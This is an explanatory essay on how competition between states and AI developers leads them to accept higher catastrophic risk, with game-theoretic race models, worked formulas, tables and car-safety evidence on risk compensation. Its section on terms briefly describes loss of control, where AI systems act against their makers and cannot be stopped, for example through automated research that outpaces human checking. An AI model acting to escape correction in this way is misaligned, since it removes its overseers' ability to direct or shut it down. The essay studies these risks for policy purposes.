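# How race pressure leads competing states to accept higher catastrophic risk

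## What it means to accept more risk because of a rival

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster for fear that a rival will get there first. Historians and strategists have long used the idea to explain arms races, especially the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since at least 2013, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to the states and companies trying to build systems at least as capable as people. These writers worry about safety because engineers who work on something dangerous normally take some precautions, such as testing for longer or leaving a capability switched off, and a rival gives them a reason to skip these.

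Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in a future AI race could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own systems if the alternative was falling behind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise expect that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners, though they doubt that China is currently racing.

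These forecasts rest on a testable claim, that *a state accepts a danger in a race that it would refuse without one*. To test it, one compares two situations that differ only in whether the state has a rival, with the same technology, knowledge of the danger and hoped-for benefits in both. If officials would go ahead in both situations, the race did not change their decision.

The claim here is that states lower their safety standards because of a rival, which is narrower than the claim that races are dangerous. A race can be dangerous even if no official lowers a standard, because two careful programmes offer more chances of an accident than one, and an arms race can end in war.

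A state without rivals has reason to be cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the standard economics of irreversible investment, in which waiting to learn more is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. Fear that someone else will move first removes the value of waiting. Even a state without rivals has some reason to hurry, since delay postpones the technology's benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions cures for diseases and faster economic growth. So the right baseline for such a state is a low tolerance for risk, though probably above zero.

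### The terms

A *safety margin* is the testing, delay, redundancy or restraint that people keep between what a system can do and what they know to be safe. One example comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and two colleagues calculated whether a bomb could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) recounts that they assumed very generous temperatures and still found no danger; the project's official historian wrote that energy losses would exceed energy production "by a reasonable factor", which was the safety margin. In AI, the margin is often time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that delays a model for extra tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

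A *shared catastrophe* harms all competitors, whoever causes it. A large nuclear war is the familiar example. With AI, a state could rush development and lose control of its own system, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, would endanger every other state. Most industrial accidents are different, because the firm that skimped on safety bears much of the damage and its competitors may gain.

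*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. One way this could happen is through fully automated AI research, in which thousands of copies of a system design their successors faster than staff can check the work. The nuclear counterpart is a chain reaction that does not stop. In 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether he was sure this would not happen, and got no clear answer.

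Specialists have not settled on one definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that this need not be permanent. An official who would accept a 10% risk of losing control for a week might not accept a 10% risk of losing it forever. Loss of control can also be "passive", when people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure among the causes of this passive form, so the race helps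 to cause it directly, however much risk anyone meant to accept.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, uses *enmity* to measure how bad a rival's safe victory would be for a competitor. A competitor with enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", read literally, implies enmity above 1. For AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Anyone who means that fears a rival's victory more than loss of control.

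### How much risk a rival makes tolerable

*Tolerated risk* is the highest chance of disaster at which a state still prefers going ahead to waiting. A simple, purely illustrative formula shows what tolerated risk depends on.

Suppose a state can go ahead now and be first, with a chance p of disaster, or wait until its own system is safe. Its own safe success is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. Let w be the chance that the state still wins safely after waiting, and r the chance that a rival that wins causes disaster.

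Going ahead is then worth 1 − p. Waiting is worth w, plus whatever comes of losing: with chance 1 − w the rival gets there first, with chance 1 − r it does so safely, and that result is worth 1 − e. The state is indifferent when

1 − p = w + (1 − w)(1 − r)(1 − e),

which rearranges to

tolerated risk = (1 − w) × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − e)].

If e = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the second factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If officials think they have an even chance of winning after a delay (w = 0.5), they tolerate a 0.30 chance of disaster. If they come to believe the rival is so close that they would have only a one in ten chance after a delay (w = 0.1), they tolerate 0.54. The risk they accept nearly doubles because their belief about the rival's progress has changed, even though the technology and everyone's dislike of the rival are the same as before. With no rival, w is 1 and the tolerated risk is zero.

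The table keeps r at 0.2 and varies the other two terms.

| Chance of still winning safely after waiting | No enmity (e = 0) | Middling enmity (e = 0.5) | Full enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

In the bottom row of the no-enmity column, a state that would be happy for its rival to succeed still tolerates an 18% chance of disaster, solely because it fears that the rival's engineers will do the job badly.

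The terms also match the case people make for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it the means to dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing. The second and third raise e, and the fourth lowers w. By this arithmetic, someone who rejects any of them should be less willing to gamble.

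The simplifications here are severe: waiting has no downside except possibly losing the race, going ahead guarantees first place, and the rival's behaviour is fixed. The last is the most misleading because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object, one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If one speeds up and the other responds by doing the same, w falls and r rises for both, and each now tolerates a risk it would have rejected a year earlier.

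Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the double-digit percentage risk they fear in AI with the limit supposedly set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who told Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb laboratory's director, that he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. With an even chance of still winning and a perfectly careful rival, that threshold implies an enmity of 0.000006, which is remarkably low when the rival is Nazi Germany. Compton did later say it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Hendrycks and colleagues place the scare after Germany's defeat, when the race with Germany was over, while Nautilus dates the conversation to July 1943, during the race. The story illustrates caution without a rival if the first date is right, but if the second is right, it is a counterexample to the causal claim, because Compton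 was under intense race pressure and would still accept almost no risk. It is probably neither, since Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, said that there had never been a threshold because ignition was impossible.

### Five routes from a rival to a thinner margin

Officials go ahead when they estimate that the danger is lower than the most they will tolerate. A rival can lead them to tolerate more danger, lead them to lower their estimate of it, or increase the real danger without changing their estimate.

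- Discounting: people in a hurry leave a danger without precedent out of the sum, as when policymakers wave away superintelligence as science fiction.
- Shortened testing: developers cut the weeks in which they would have found the fault, and so accept whatever the tests would have shown.
- Risk compensation: a real improvement in safety makes people confident enough to go faster, and they spend some or all of the gain on speed.
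- Overestimates of the rival: an inflated picture of the other side's progress lowers w, with the effect just calculated.
- Removal from debate: leaders present the technology as a matter of national survival, and the people who would have disputed the estimates lose their hearing.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. His point applies to all five. If one side's officials believe they are in a race, that belief can still reduce their side's safety margin even when no race exists.

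### What else could explain a thin margin

Thin safety margins are common in places where nobody is racing. Before anyone blames a rival, the evidence has to exclude five other explanations.

People who do not know of a danger have not accepted it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a case that would count as accepting it, in which two teams both understand the danger and still divert effort from safety to beat each other. To show that decision-makers accepted a risk, a historian therefore needs proof that a warning reached them.

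Secrecy can produce the same result within government. AI developers know which safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information never reaches governments, so a minister who approves a dangerous system may not have been told about the problems. Races also lead to secrecy, so it matters whether the race or the secrecy came first.

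*Poor organisation* also creates risk whether or not a state has a rival. Some agencies lack the staff to assess a frontier model, and legislation takes years while capabilities change from month to month.

*Profit* is the hardest to separate from the rest. Much of the harm from a faulty AI system falls on outsiders, so even a monopolist would spend too little on preventing it. Firms within a single country also race one another, which creates race pressure without any rivalry between states. And companies that already wanted looser rules can cite a foreign rival to argue for them. OpenAI, for example, has opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt America's position against China. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some in the industry deliberately inflate the Chinese threat. Evidence that a company reduced its testing after news from abroad, and not after a domestic competitor's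 launch, would help distinguish the effect of foreign rivalry from the effects of profit and domestic competition.

*Ideology* covers people who would continue regardless, because they object to regulation on principle or think the danger is absurd. A survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

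A harder case is when officials speed up because they think delay is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that states are most likely to misjudge each other during the long, uncertain period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Others argue that safety researchers need more capable models to study. Officials who sincerely believe either argument have accepted no additional risk by their own estimate, even if they turn out to be wrong.

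### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, say they "simply assume" that the chance of disaster grows as a team skimps on precautions. Such a model can show that a plausible remedy makes matters worse, which intuition might miss, but it cannot establish that any government has the values built into the model.

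Laboratory experiments come closest to removing the rival while holding everything else constant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The design was meant to separate the effect of the state of the race from the effects of the level of risk and each player's own appetite for it. The weakness is that the players risked only a payoff in a game, while a cabinet deciding about a real weapon has advisers, voters and more to fear. Simulation games can include experienced officials, but the designers have usually made the rival part of the scenario.

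Cold War archives record decisions made when the stakes were real, and they sometimes show who knew what and when. But there is no comparison case in which the Soviet Union was absent. The archives also come only from a world that survived, so they may make the risks people took look better judged than they were.

The conduct of governments and AI companies since 2023 is relevant evidence because it involves the technology and decision-makers in question, but their motives are hard to determine. Public statements about China come largely from people who stand to gain by making them. Elections, investment booms and new models have also coincided, so a dropped commitment usually has several possible causes.

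## Models in which competitors cut safety to win

The tolerated-risk formula treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but real rivals react. Armstrong and colleagues built a model in which all competitors react to one another. They released it in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models of risky technology races extend it.

### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity.

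The ceiling µ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by doing this, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can.

A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, because a high score is useless when there is nobody to beat. All the danger in this model therefore comes from competition, but only because Armstrong and colleagues gave a lone developer no reason to hurry. Because the model assumes that rivals cause risk, it can only show how much they cause under various conditions.

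Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each time it wins where a rival would have won, it gains s − s(1 − e), which is se. The total gain is εse/µ.
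- It was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε. The total cost is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = µ/(en), and

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise.

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.50. If one team takes complete precautions (s = 1), the other does best with s of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and the sequence continues down to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25 at the equilibrium, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete precautions.

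### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1,

so weaker teams take more risk. The overall chance of disaster is 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1.

If everybody's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stops trying when the two are equal, which gives

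leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and so runs a 90% risk of disaster. The average risk over all possible gaps is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is larger, the average risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, calculated from these formulas and their counterparts for large µ.

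| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This is partly because a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, so a team that knows it is weak expects to lose and has little reason to avoid extra risk. Strong teams use some of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together. In the top row, scores spread over a full point under complete ignorance but over only half a point when teams know their own capability, so in the second case a small cut in safety overtakes twice as many possible rivals. As a result, even the strongest possible team chooses s = 0.5,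 the level every team would choose in ignorance, and all the others choose less.

It is less clear whether risk rises further when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their formulas don't always support this. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42, because any leader who is ahead by more than half a point can take complete precautions. Publication does more harm when enmity and µ are both high. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner emerges only when every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas with public knowledge it is enough for the top two teams to be close.

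### Decisive races

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. That gives teams an unusually strong reason to shave off a little more safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states, and call a state's capability minus its safety its performance, k. The chance that state 1 wins is

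exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. Suppose one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's. It wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10, and over 99% if m = 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

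More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that don't know their rival's capability. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one, and in their simulations the risk dips slightly once the decisiveness parameter m passes about 20.

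Whether states are safer knowing about each other also depends on decisiveness, m. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, evenly matched states that can see each other gain little by cutting safety, so they restore their precautions quickly. A weak state that can't see its rival never learns that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks. The threshold of 6 depends on the chosen values, and the difference in risk between public and private knowledge may be small. At infinite m, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 0.49 for both.

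Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's technology cause harm, for example when both states run dangerous tests before either succeeds. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and depends more on the other's care. Under the original assumptions, two ignorant teams with µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5 take no risk. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety, their chance of disaster is 0.25. At full enmity, the same change raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.75. This version seems to fit AI better, because a company that comes second still has a powerful system.

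The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues match one case to each combination of public or private knowledge with a large or small gap, which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to test it. The space race is their example of a close public race, because the United States hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme is their example of a close private race with little risk, but its rivals weren't racing, because they didn't know there was a programme to catch up with.

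They also cite the atomic bomb as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States was spending heavily and, by their account, giving less weight to safety. But the narrower estimates also showed that a bomb was feasible, which would have attracted funding even without a German programme.

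### When a laggard gambles

A *laggard* is a competitor that is behind but still in the race. In the public version of the basic model, a state that is far behind gives up, so the leader can be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race as unfolding over time and reaches a different result.

Two states learn about a technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. At the third level, it can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

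Their condition for restraint can be worked out by hand. Suppose the states are level and both intend to wait until the technology is safe. Each expects to lose half the time, so waiting has an expected cost of e/2. Let q be the chance that deploying the cautious version now would end the race, whether in victory or disaster, and d the chance that it would cause a disaster. Deploying now avoids q × e/2 of expected loss and adds d. Both states therefore hold back as long as

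e × q ≤ 2d.

If enmity or the technology's effectiveness is somewhat higher than this, two evenly matched states deploy the cautious version, while a laggard prefers to wait until it has caught up. A close race is then more dangerous than an uneven one. But if both enmity and effectiveness are high, the laggard deploys at once. It has only just learned to build the technology, so it has no cautious version that is equally powerful. In one illustration, a laggard's attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, while a state with more knowledge could get the same performance at a 1% risk, so the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

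Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level can hope to win honestly, but someone slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only chance. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the runner behind causes a disaster that would hurt both.

For AI, this means that a rival's distance matters only in combination with its hostility and with how useful its inferior system would be. A government that slows a hostile rival without putting it out of the race could make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues nonetheless caution third countries against trying to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest reducing enmity instead, which never raises the risk in their model. (Making the technology somewhat safer sometimes does.)

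Their conclusions also describe the best case, because they study the least risky equilibrium when the model has several, and real states might settle on a worse one. The same pattern appears in their model when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, so it doesn't depend on a shared catastrophe.

### More competitors and a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of doom if it reaches AGI. When more firms share a fixed total of industry resources, together they put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

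They also find a critical market size above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and doom is worth −1 to every firm. With ten equal firms and a 20% risk of doom, each firm can expect 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.12. They would all be better off if nobody built AGI, because each would then get 0. But if one firm leaves and the risk falls only to 19%, that firm can expect −0.19, so it stays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends this logic with a model in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy.

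Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on doom risk depends on the number of competitors. When that number is below a critical size, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk, but in a more crowded market the extra resources raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase doom risk where there are few competitors and reduce it where there are many.

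A firm can also gain by committing itself to go slower, because competitors that believe the commitment slow down too, but making it believable is difficult. In the basic model, if two ignorant teams are at full enmity with µ = 1 and one binds itself to complete precautions, the other's best reply is a safety level of 0.82 instead of 0.5. The committed team then wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the risk of disaster drops from 0.50 to 0.12.

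Models differ on whether adding competitors increases the risk. In the basic model it usually does, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, more teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds more generally that adding competitors reduces risk. In that model, competitors choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and a catastrophe follows if any of them passes an unknown threshold. They all end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on whoever values winning most. With more competitors, a small loosening by any one of them does less to change who wins, so each has less reason to loosen. Polborn's formula implies that risk is highest with two competitors, provided that the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe.

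Polborn is an author of both papers, and their results differ because of their assumptions. In the 2026 model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and more of it goes to speed as the number of firms grows. The 2025 model has no such pool, and restraint does not directly reduce a developer's payoff. In both models, going from one developer to two makes development more dangerous, but their results differ on going from two to five. The step from one to two is the relevant one for a contest between the United States and China.

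### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these models have a single prize that one competitor wins outright. Polborn's results hold even if competitors divide the prize, as long as a small technical advantage brings a much larger share. If that advantage is decisive enough, every competitor drops all restraint, even when winning is worth very little compared with the catastrophe. The recklessness therefore comes from the steepness of the reward, and an undivided prize is one way to make it steep. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the basic model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a competitor's success to disaster if being first isn't a large advantage, which in the model means lower enmity and more safety.

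With a milder advantage, competition can make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technologies that can each release a product now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market but shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. If testing is unreliable, each firm may therefore wait for the other to release first. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early, to releasing too little, to not releasing at all, which is also the best joint outcome. However, the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm. That would be impossible after a permanent loss of control, so the cases in which firms don't release too early apply mainly to smaller accidents.

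Researchers disagree about how much a state would gain by winning a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument that states should race because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject this argument, partly because they think the benefits of winning may be overestimated. If they are right, a government that races has misjudged its own interests. The models would still describe its behaviour, because they depend on what competitors believe they would gain.

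The models also assume that safety always slows development, and in the basic one each point of safety lowers the score by exactly one point. Rendall and colleagues hold that this is broadly true of AGI, which they think is faster and easier to build if one ignores safety. For current products it is often false. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should encourage safety spending. An AI system that reliably follows instructions, for example, is safer and also sells better. But the same paper concludes that AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, which brings few short-term rewards. The assumption therefore seems more accurate for the disasters these models are about than for everyday failures.

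Competitors in the basic model also know exactly how much risk each level of safety carries. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could have bounded the chance of igniting the atmosphere at just under three in a million. If competitors underestimate the danger, the true risk at equilibrium is higher than the risk they chose.

These models also simplify by treating each competitor as a single decision-maker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the race as a series of moves between two main players, the United States and China. In practice, several companies in each country choose how much to test. Counting five developers instead of two countries raises the basic model's risk at full enmity with no information from 0.50 to 0.80. The higher figure probably overstates the risk, since two American companies are unlikely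 to regard each other's success as equal to disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for one difference between governments by assuming that democracies regard a disaster as worse than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy then takes more risk against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. But they base the assumption on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is weak evidence of how a government would supervise an AI laboratory.

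Results about firms apply only partly to states. The finding that competitors race even when their expected value is negative applies well, because a country that stays out of the race would still suffer from a shared catastrophe. The effect of splitting a fixed pool of resources is a poor fit for states, because a second state entering a race brings its own money, engineers and computers, and states can raise their spending. The United States, for example, put more than 4% of its federal budget into its space agency from 1964 to 1966. The remedies are the hardest to apply to states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer, any of which a government could impose on its own companies. No authority could impose them on both the United States and China, so the two would have to agree to them and find a way to verify each other's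 compliance.

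## When safer technology lets rivals race faster

Safety research needs no treaty, so it is an option even when rival governments cannot agree to slow down, but it may not reduce the danger. A developer that finds a way to make its systems safer can build the systems it had planned with less danger, or build more powerful ones at the old level of danger. Competition with a rival is a strong reason to choose the more powerful systems. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called *risk compensation*.

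### Evidence from cars

Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied American car safety rules in 1975. The federal government had made several features compulsory in the 1960s, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman's most confident finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He reasoned that drivers with less to fear from a crash drive faster or less carefully, which endangers pedestrians and cyclists. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also from 1975, more cautiously found the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

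Later researchers mostly found that the rules had saved lives. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures, while other studies had found large falls in occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles and linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also fell somewhat, although Peltzman's theory predicts a rise. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but found no significant support for risk compensation.

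Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that analysis to 2019. They estimate that laws allowing police to stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, because a driver's belt does not protect them. In most of the calculations, these deaths did not rise, even four or more years after a law took effect. A few, including some that gave populous states more weight, did show an increase.

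None of these studies measures how much of the benefit drivers lost by driving less carefully, because nobody could observe the same drivers with belts and their old habits. The 5% to 9% is the benefit that remained after any change in driving. For seat belts, the loss was probably small. Evidence on cycling helmets is more mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the protection probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

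Motor racing seems to differ from ordinary driving. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example, reports especially strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, whereas an ordinary driver gains little from recklessness. If this difference in incentives explains the contrast, studies of commuters will understate how much AI developers would compensate in a close race.

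Risk compensation is different from *moral hazard*, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, whereas insurance only changes who pays for it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that car insurance increased traffic deaths, which is an example of moral hazard. A government that promised to cover an AI company's damages would also create moral hazard, and could remove it by withdrawing the promise. Risk compensation is harder to remove because nobody wants to withdraw a safety improvement.

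### The safety-performance tradeoff

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to competing AI developers. Modeling Cooperation, the group that programmed the app, opens *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act as people intend, and every company learns how to use it. Yet several years later, the systems that companies release are as risky as before.

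In the model, each developer faces a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety, much as an investor must accept more risk for higher expected returns. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system of any given performance is less dangerous. This includes higher-performance systems that had been too dangerous to build, and competition pushes developers towards them. By building these systems, developers can lose the entire safety gain.

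Rivals cannot respond to safer technology by racing faster once they reach a performance ceiling, beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive. Any further safety improvement then reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation points out that safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the ceiling. Companies that hold back out of caution still have room to speed up when the technology becomes safer.

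In an invented example, two rivals choose performance levels p and p′. The one that chooses p wins with probability p/(p + p′) and, if it wins, causes a disaster with probability p/A, where A is the quality of the safety technology available to both. The payoffs are the same as in the basic model of Armstrong and colleagues, and e again stands for enmity.

Suppose both choose the same p, so the risk of disaster is R = p/A. Now one of them raises its performance by a tiny amount ε:

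- Its chance of winning rises by ε/(4p). Winning is worth e(1 − R) more than losing, so the gain is εe(1 − R)/(4p).
- It was already going to win half the time, and in those cases the risk rises by ε/A. The cost is ε/(2A).

At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so e(1 − R) = 2R, and

risk of disaster = e/(2 + e).

The result does not depend on A. If A doubles and both rivals double their performance, every probability in the game stays the same, so neither rival has a new reason to be careful. The table shows the result at full enmity (e = 1).

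| Quality of safety technology, A | Performance, no ceiling | Risk, no ceiling | Performance, ceiling of 1 | Risk, ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/12 |

With a ceiling of 1, better safety technology makes no difference until A exceeds 3. Without a ceiling it never makes a difference, and each rival's expected payoff stays at one third, so the breakthrough doesn't even benefit the competitors. (The public might benefit from more capable technology, which the example leaves out.)

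False confidence is worse. If both rivals believe that a new method has raised A from 3 to 6 when it has had no effect, and there is no ceiling, they double their performance and the true risk rises from one third to two thirds.

### Compensation without a rival

Developers might take more risk after a safety breakthrough even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that chooses its capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. Everyone survives with probability exp(−C/S). The laboratory gets C + k if everyone survives, where k is the value of life without AI, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k.

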